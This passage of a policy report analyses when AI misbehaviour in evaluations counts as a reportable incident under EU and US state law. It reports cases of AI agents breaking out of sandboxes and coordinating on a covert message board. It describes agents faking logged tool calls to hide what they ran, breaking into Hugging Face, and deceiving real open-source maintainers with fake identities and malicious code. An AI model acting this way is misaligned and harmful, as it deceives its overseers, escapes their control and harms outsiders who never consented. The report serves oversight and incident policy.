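Article 3(49) doesn't list cybersecurity breaches as a separate outcome, so the Code is more explicit than the Act about the kind of event that happened in the summer of 2026. But the Code is voluntary and can't change the legal definition, so a company could argue that a breach that leads to none of the Act's four outcomes isn't a serious incident, even if it looks like one on the Code's list.

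### A model enters a stranger's server

Suppose a developer covered by all of these laws tests a model's hacking ability in a sandbox. The model enters an unrelated company's server through an opening nobody noticed, copies some login credentials and stops. Nobody is injured, and the server keeps working.

| Rule | Is it reportable? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, catastrophe and control limbs in California, New York and Illinois | No | "death or bodily injury"; "catastrophic risk" |
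| Deception limb in the same three states | No, unless the model also deceived its developer, and doubtful even then | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer"; "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | No | The rules cover planned trials of high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 3(49) | Possibly | Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights |
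| EU Code of Practice | Probably, within five days for companies that signed it | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack |

The result under state law could change if the transcripts showed the model hiding its network traffic from the developer's monitors. The exemption for deception tests wouldn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking. The developer would still have to decide whether the event demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Stolen credentials that gave access to a power company's control systems could support that conclusion, but credentials for a small online shop would be much weaker evidence.

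In the EU, if the credentials the model copied identified real people, taking them could breach data-protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. The case for a reportable incident would be much weaker if the credentials belonged to an anonymous test account. The developer would also find it harder to invoke the exclusion for pre-release testing if it had already placed the model on the EU market.

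OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. If Sol was already on the EU market, the EU AI Act's exclusion for pre-market testing could cover at most part of the event. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule requires AI developers to tell the public when their models escape. Depending on what the credentials gave access to, the company that owned the server might have to notify its customers, while the developer might not have to report anything to the state under SB 53. Computer-misuse law could still apply to the intrusion, because that law depends on whether the owner authorised access.

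### What developers reported in 2026

No public record shows that a developer reported a 2026 test breach under SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed breakouts that summer, but none triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cited Politico. SB 53 reports are confidential, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that none was filed. The Office of Emergency Services only has to publish anonymised totals, starting in 2027. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but didn't mention an SB 53 report. The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force, so they required no reports.

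The EU has a fuller public record. At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This doesn't establish that the companies did so because Article 55 required it.

ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed in September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The report concerned agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's that had used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Independent researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Regnier declined to give the date of the report, but he linked it to the AI Act's requirement that such notifications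 be accurate. This is the clearest public example of a developer reporting unauthorised AI activity under the Act. The article doesn't establish whether the agents were being evaluated at the time, so the case isn't a confirmed report of a test breach.

The AI Office can also investigate without first deciding that a serious incident took place. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 91 allows it to demand documents showing that a provider complies with the Act. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

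Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, links the requests to the Hugging Face breach and to Anthropic's three unauthorised intrusions. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

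California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used a different kind of law when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Those claims concern how OpenAI ran the test, so they don't depend on whether the breach was a critical safety incident. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

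### Proposals to close the gap

OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information. This closely matches the case of the stranger's server. But the quoted wording adds only a duty to monitor, so unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer would have to watch for such a breach but might not have to report it.

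Arnold and Llerena argue that current laws require a developer to establish facts such as deception or increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, even though reports are meant to help establish those facts. They would change the definition so that developers have to report events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, including unexpected behaviour and security failures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary.

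A broader reporting duty would cover more evaluation findings as well as more breaches. An unexpected result in a fully contained test could change a regulator's view of a model even though it affected nobody. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden through confidential handling, periodic reports for less urgent events and the option to combine and anonymise results. They also warn against a duty that applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, unless the law sets minimum standards for those assessments. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting by testing less.

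## Did the effects stay inside the isolated environment?

Under the containment test, misbehaviour in an evaluation is only a finding while its effects stay inside the isolated environment, and becomes an incident once they get out. The test suits evaluators, who build sandboxes to contain such effects. But a model under test usually sits inside several nested environments, so the answer depends on which one a person means.

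### The layers of containment

Evaluators usually run a model in a container, a walled-off space on a computer that holds one run and its files. The container sits on the evaluator's network, which may provide services that many runs share, such as software downloads. The public internet lies outside that network, and there the model could reach third parties' systems.

These four layers allow three versions of the containment test:

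- On the container version, an event is an incident once its effects leave the model's own container.
- On the network version, it is an incident once the model gets from the evaluator's network to the public internet without permission.
- On the third-party version, it is an incident once the model affects a system or account that belongs to someone outside the test.

OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, describes an early case in which the versions give different answers. OpenAI had given the model a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which it had to break into a mock system and retrieve hidden data. A bug kept the mock system from starting. The model looked for the system on the test network, found a service on the host machine that a misconfiguration had left open, and used that service to get the data without solving the exercise.

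The model had left its assigned workspace but not OpenAI's infrastructure, so the event counts as an incident only if the boundary is the container. OpenAI treated it as a finding. It called the behaviour benign and compared it to ordinary system administration, but added that the model had gathered extra access when it couldn't reach its goal the intended way. Two years later, OpenAI's models did the same on a far larger scale and crossed every layer of containment.

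### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 on its models' break-in at Hugging Face. It describes what the models' agents did from April to July. Agents are copies of a model that each work on a task with tools such as a command line. OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings, but the report is still the account of the company responsible.

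OpenAI's agents could not download software directly from the internet. They got it from an internal package server running Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog. The first known case of an agent writing a file to this server was on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to attack the package server to get internet access and failed.

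On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes began writing their own, and the server became an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had given all the agents a shared login for downloading software, so they could do this without breaking in.

On 26 May, some agents used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and message-board activity around that time. Separately, the same day, other agents with limited internet access through an approved route found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small application there. OpenAI found no evidence linking this activity to the July break-in.

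On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package server. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

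The agents' heavy use of the server crashed it late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that the server had been compromised at administrator level, opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July and reported the flaw to JFrog. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

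Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July through a different flaw in the rebuilt server. They also started a new message board. On 9 July they broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and began using a leaked login for a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

The agents extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July and began running their own commands there that afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from a single compromised process to administrative access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging platform.

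Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

OpenAI discovered the attack because of damage to its own systems. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the package server, where agents running another unreleased model had regained administrator control using material left by earlier agents. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at Organization 1. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July.

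### At what date was it an incident?

| Version of the test | First date it was met | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Container | 20 April | An agent wrote a file to the shared package server |
| Network | 26 May | Agents used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet |
| Third-party | 13 May | An agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to search for a file |

Under every version of the test, the events would have counted as an incident by 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The third-party version was met before the network version because the agent on 13 May was in an experiment with approved internet access and didn't have to escape to use a stranger's credential.

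These are strict readings, and some of the early events look trivial. A stray file on a server harms nobody, so a looser container version would first apply on 26 June, when agents took control of the server, or on 4 July, when it crashed. A looser third-party version might exclude one search with a credential that its owner had exposed. It would be harder to exclude agents creating things on Hugging Face with other people's credentials on 26 May, and impossible to exclude the break-ins of 9 and 11 July.

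OpenAI used the word "incident" for two events. Its responders opened a security incident on 5 July, when they found the compromised server, and its report uses "the incident" for the July evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The report describes everything from April to early July, including the server's compromise, as activity before the incident. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

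Calling the May events an incident might not have protected Hugging Face. When OpenAI did open an incident, on 5 July, it fixed the flaw it knew about, restarted the evaluations two days later and lost containment again within about a day. The responders had dealt with the compromised server and the flaw that let the agents in. To prevent what followed, they would also have needed to ask why so many agents were attacking the server and how they were cooperating.

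OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for escalation. Under its new plan, an attempt to get past a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents can trigger an escalation. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for.

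Counting any effect outside the container as an incident works well for internal alerts because it gives the earliest warning. As a definition for public reporting, it would produce many minor cases. OpenAI's training runs include many tasks that a fault has made impossible, and agents given such tasks often probe whatever else they can reach. Regulators would learn little from a report on every stray file, and reports of effects on third parties would be rarer and more useful.

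### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises examining the July events. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

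Most of the agents that looked for a way around their tasks had unknowingly received impossible ones. According to OpenAI, ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues thought the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated, and they broke in mainly for clues about how it worked. The reviewers understood that no such check existed, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the answers.

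According to the reviewers, the agents knew the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for others. The attack is therefore strong evidence about the models' behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues also found that logs can be unreliable evidence of whether containment held. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed contained tool calls that agents had faked, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the observed attempts affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they finished their own.

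OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information. The reviewers judged that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Almost all the data they examined dated from 7 July or later. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts, and caught it making errors. Their work supports the account of July well, but the account of the April and May events, which decide the dates in the table above, comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own investigation.

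### The case for the containment test

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published a result from its pre-release testing of GPT-6 Astra. The test was a simulation in which the model could attack software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the result. Containment matters in such a test because a supply-chain attack targets software that other people build on, so the damage can spread to everyone who uses it.

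Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, none of which AISI had asked for. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

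Every developer Astra deceived was part of the simulation, and the malicious code reached no live system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in another AISI evaluation had also used fake identities to get malicious code into open-source software two months earlier, in July, but they did so on the live internet. Real maintainers had to deal with the code, and AISI declared a security incident.

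Containment also lets evaluators study dangerous behaviour often enough to measure it. They can run a simulated attack many times, compare models and vary the instructions, which nobody could do with real open-source projects. If contained attacks counted as incidents, AISI would have had to record one for nearly three in ten of its Astra runs, even though the simulation had worked as intended.

The containment test does not measure how worrying a contained result is. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI's main caveat was that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, but AISI still thought it possible that Astra would attempt such behaviour outside one.

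OpenAI viewed Astra more favourably after a different simulation, concluding that it was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. AISI's and OpenAI's results can both be right, because AISI tested a narrow hacking scenario and OpenAI tested a broad range of tasks. Both results are findings rather than incidents, because neither simulation affected anyone outside the test.

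### When outsiders are affected without an escape

A model can harm outsiders without escaping its sandbox. AISI stressed that the July case was not a sandbox escape, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. Similarly, when OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face users' credentials on 26 May, they reached the internet through the approved route, so someone checking only for a sandbox breach would have found nothing wrong.

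The objection works against the containment test if the test is whether the model broke through a technical barrier. It is weaker if the test is where the effects ended up, because the effects reached strangers in both cases. But if the evaluator has opened the environment to the internet, it is unclear what counts as inside it.

One answer is to define containment by the systems and actions the operator has approved, rather than by technical barriers. An agent given internet access to download tools would then leave containment if it used a stranger's login, even if no technical barrier prevented it. This definition handles the May and July cases well, but it depends on the operator having stated the scope clearly and having had the right to approve everything in it. For example, an evaluator cannot bring a stranger's server into scope just by listing it.

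A test's containment should be judged by whether its effects stayed inside the tester's environment, not by whether a third party's defences held. When OpenAI's agents broke into the customer's application at Modal, they took control of the customer's container but got no further. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." OpenAI's containment had still failed, because its agents had reached the customer's container.

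Containment is also hard to verify while an evaluation is running. Between 8 and 19 July, OpenAI ran hacking evaluations in an environment it believed was isolated. Hugging Face, which did not know about the evaluations, had already recognised a security incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that under current systems AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments. An evaluator's belief that nothing got out is weak evidence of containment unless somebody has checked the traffic and asked outside parties whether they were affected.

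### When a breach stays on the tester's property

The opposite problem arises when a model breaks through a boundary but affects only the organisation running the test. The o1 exercise was a mild example. A more recent one is from Zero Energy, an AISI evaluation in which models attack the simulated network of a fictional company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

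AISI listed the misconfiguration among the caveats to its results. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the researchers as saying that all the runs took place "with the internet off". The models had more access than AISI intended, but only to a mock network they were supposed to attack, so there is no reason to call the misconfiguration an incident. It made the exercise easier and the results harder to interpret, and AISI plans to correct it in future versions.

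The attack on OpenAI's package server also stayed within the tester's systems at first, but it was much more serious. The agents took over a shared service that was not their target, created accounts that would outlast their tasks, and then made the service unavailable to everyone else. On 19 July, agents went further into OpenAI's systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and created openings that could have exposed some internal infrastructure to the internet.

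Under the network and third-party versions of the test, this kind of attack counts as a finding rather than an incident if it never leaves OpenAI's network. That seems wrong when a company has had to rebuild its systems. The OECD's and the AI Incident Database's definitions are broader, because neither requires the harmed party to be an outsider.

The Zero Energy error affected a mock system built for models to attack, while the package server attack affected a working service that other people relied on. For breaches that stay on the tester's property, this distinction is more useful than the number of layers a model has crossed. Under it, the o1 exercise would remain a finding, because the model reached OpenAI's host machine but did no reported damage there. The package server attack would count as an incident by 4 July at the latest.

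## Had the people and organisations affected agreed?

Under the consent test, misbehaviour in an evaluation is a finding if everyone affected had agreed to take part, and an incident if anyone had not. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2026 case counts as an incident on this test because its agents targeted strangers who had not agreed to take part. The containment test is harder to apply to this case because the agents used internet access that AISI had given them.

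Security professionals have long worked by a similar rule. A company can hire someone to break into its network, but the same actions would be a crime without the company's permission.

### Whose agreement counts

The two parties that normally agree to an evaluation are the developer, which supplies the model, and the evaluator, which runs the test. A model with internet access can affect others. It may open accounts on a code-sharing platform such as GitHub. It may try to deceive a person or break into an organisation's systems. It can also affect bystanders, such as people who download a program the model has tampered with.

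A person or organisation can agree only on its own behalf. GitHub could let an evaluator open test accounts, but it couldn't agree for a programmer to be deceived by a model. A developer and an evaluator can accept a risk to their own computers, but not to a stranger's computer.

Taken literally, the test is too strict, because almost any use of the internet affects somebody. If a model downloads a program from a public website, the site's owner hasn't agreed to take part in a safety evaluation. But the owner offers downloads to everyone, so the model needs no further permission. A workable version of the test assumes that the owner of a public service has agreed to its ordinary use. People can still dispute how much the owner's offer covers.

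### How security testers get permission

In a penetration test, a hired tester tries to break into an organisation's systems so that the organisation can fix the weaknesses. Beforehand, the tester and the client agree in writing which systems the tester may attack, which methods are allowed and whom to call if something breaks. The US standards agency NIST calls this agreement the rules of engagement in its 2008 guide to security testing. Testers treat systems outside the agreed list as off limits, and they usually need specific approval to deceive the client's employees.

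The client must also have the right to give permission. A company that rents its servers from a cloud provider can allow only the testing that the provider's rules permit.

In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired two testers from the security company Coalfire to try to get into courthouses, including one in Dallas County. The testers carried a letter of authorisation, but sheriff's deputies arrested them because the county owned the building and didn't know about the test. The court administration had consented in writing, but its right to do so was in dispute. Prosecutors dropped the charges in early 2020.

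### What "authorisation" means in computer-misuse law

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into that part of the system for his work and his purpose did not matter. The Court left open whether limits written only in a contract or policy count, or whether there has to be a technical barrier.

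In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers only whom to charge, so it doesn't change the statute or prevent a hacked company from suing.

In the UK, under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control access of that kind and lacks the consent of someone who is. The words "of that kind" limit consent to particular kinds of access. In a 1999 extradition case, the House of Lords held that an American Express employee's permission to open certain customer accounts did not authorise her to open others, as she had done.

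Both statutes fit AI evaluations poorly. They depend partly on a person's state of mind, since the US offence requires intentional access and the basic UK offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. An evaluator who honestly believed that a model was attacking only a mock network would have a strong defence, even though the server's owner had never consented. The statutes are also about computers, so they might not apply to a model that only lied to someone in a public discussion. The consent test covers both situations because it depends on what the affected people agreed to, whatever the tester knew.

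### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for hacking exercises. It did 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and Sol took two in a single run. The five other models took none. AISI cautioned that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one Mythos 5 agent. The split between the two models is also weak evidence about which is safer, because the report doesn't establish that AISI tested them under matching conditions, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a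 Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) pointed out.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and settled on two real software developers because they happened to match details of the simulated network. Neither had any connection to AISI.

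The model submitted a malicious change to an open-source project that one of the two developers maintained, and spent about 34 hours trying to get it accepted. It wrote to both developers under invented identities, and created a second account that it used to pose as an ordinary user of the software and vouch for the code. AISI also found that the model had planted hidden instructions aimed at other people's AI coding assistants.

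Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, altered its earlier submission and argued with him from both accounts. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that Demir didn't realise he was arguing with AI and began to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in his own isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the change.

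The other runs were less serious, but some also involved outsiders. One Mythos 5 agent publicly offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. In another run, Mythos 5 tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account, according to XenoSpectrum. Sol opened accounts with six internet service providers and put attack tools online, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Sol's target was a machine in the simulated network, so the outsiders affected were the providers.

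AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The institute declared a security incident, stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. In October, AISI (2026) still called the event serious, although it had found no resulting real-world harm and no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox.

AISI's reasons for calling the event an "incident" are close to the consent test, although it didn't put them that way. In its first report, AISI stressed that the agents had acted against real people and organisations, and in its October analysis it described those affected as people not involved in the evaluation. Under the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm, the same event would more naturally count as a hazard.

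### Who had agreed to what

| Party | Part in the July events | Had it agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Supplied the models and let AISI switch off the classifiers | Yes, to the evaluation |
| AISI | Ran the evaluation and allowed internet access | Yes, but not to attacks on outsiders |
| GitHub | Hosted the fake accounts and the malicious code | No, and it confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms |
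| The two developers | Received malicious code and deceptive messages | No |
| Demir | Spent time exposing the code while fake users contradicted him | No |

The maintainer hadn't agreed to receive disguised malware or to have invented users vouch for it, though his case is the most arguable. Open-source projects invite strangers to submit code, and maintainers know that some of it will be bad, so someone could say that he had agreed in advance to judge whatever arrived. But the invitation is for contributions that people believe to be useful.

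Demir also took part by choice, in that nobody made him examine the code. According to AISI's technical report, the agent briefly had access to the sandbox of an outside user who was suspicious and was testing some of its code. Running a suspect program in isolation is a sensible precaution, and it doesn't give the program's maker permission to enter the sandbox.

AISI's own consent had limits too, but the institute hadn't spelled them out to the agents. A penetration tester gets a list of permitted targets, whereas AISI's agents got an open internet connection. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the technical report as acknowledging that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

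OpenAI gave a slightly different account, saying that Sol's two actions used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. Both accounts could be true if the prompt prohibited particular routes without setting general rules for internet use. In some runs, AISI had also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent believed that no permitted solution existed. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

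The dispute matters for judging the models and AISI's preparation, but it doesn't affect whether the maintainer had agreed. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough. Part of that risk fell on people who had no say in the decision.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the summer's incidents as alike. He told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that AISI, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had enabled internet access on purpose. That difference helps to establish who was at fault. But the outside organisations hadn't agreed in any of the cases, so the consent test gives the same result for all of them.

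### When the model decides that its targets are fictional

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If they had been, no consent would have been needed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined how the model came to this view and whether it affected the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

The AISI researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model had been relying on just before it submitted the malicious code. They added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation, then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

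After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that operators would normally put such limits in the instructions, not in a summary of past work, so that rate may not hold for a clearly worded prompt.

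Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 often based its view on poor evidence. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid pointed towards the maintainer being simulated, a pattern they call motivated reasoning.

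These experiments suggest that evaluators can't rely on a model to hold back when those affected haven't consented, even when it can describe the problem correctly. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models attacked far less often in both AISI's and Anthropic's follow-up tests. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI couldn't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

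### Notice afterwards

Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and, with its help, notified the users the agents had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. According to iTnews, it has since scanned about 40,000 old evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing.

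These notices help people check their systems, change their passwords or seek compensation. They don't turn the event into an agreed test, because they came after the maintainer had lost the chance to refuse. The EU's consent rule for real-world trials of high-risk AI likewise requires agreement beforehand.

Research ethics allows a limited exception, under which psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers about the purpose of an experiment and explain it afterwards. But the volunteers know that they are in a study, and an ethics board normally reviews the deception in advance. The developers in AISI's case did not know of any study, and no one had reviewed the deception in advance because no one had planned it.

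AISI said in August that it intended to have an independent review done by METR, the evaluation organisation that had examined OpenAI's agents. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for the review. A separate agreement between METR and Anthropic covers four incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations, but not the AISI case.

### The gig worker in the GPT-4 test

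A much smaller case came three years earlier. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes how the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions of the model could gather resources and copy themselves. In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit for help with a visual puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out automated programs.

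The worker asked, half jokingly, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers at the centre reportedly used the website on the model's behalf, so people were involved throughout.

OpenAI presented the episode as a finding about the model. On a strict consent test it is an incident, though a minor one. The worker had agreed to do a small job for a stranger, but when he asked the question that mattered to him, he got a false answer. He had not agreed to be deceived, and he did not know he was part of an experiment.

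There is a reasonable case for treating this as a finding rather than an incident. The worker did the kind of job he offered to the public, and nothing suggests that he lost money or suffered harm. If every lie to an outsider counted as an incident regardless of its effects, the category would fill up with cases in which a chatbot briefly pretended to be human. An incident register that counts only harms would leave this case out, but a research ethics board would still want to know why nobody had asked for the worker's consent. Testers could have avoided the problem by hiring someone who had agreed to take part in a study without knowing its exact purpose.

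### The escape that a researcher had asked for

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a researcher asked an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message when it succeeded. The model did both. Without being asked, it also reportedly posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites.

Under the consent test, the escape alone was a finding, because Anthropic owned the sandbox and its researcher had asked the model to try it. Under a strict version of the containment test, it would have been an incident, even though the model's whole task was to break out. Consent to the escape didn't include consent to publicise it. Anthropic had accepted a known risk to one of its own systems, and the model added another by exposing information about a weakness.

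The operators of the websites are also affected, but only slightly. If anyone can post there, the model's posts were probably ordinary use, unlike the fake accounts in AISI's case. The model mainly exceeded what Anthropic itself had agreed to. That makes the publication an incident on a strict reading of the consent test, and many companies would settle it internally.

It also matters who at the company gives permission. A researcher can approve an attack on a test machine but may have no authority to approve one on the company's main network. The Iowa testers had the same problem on a larger scale.

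### The flawed patches sent to Linux

Computer scientists have already argued about consent in an experiment that didn't involve AI. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could hide weaknesses in useful fixes to open-source software. Without asking first, they sent a small number of deliberately flawed patches to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

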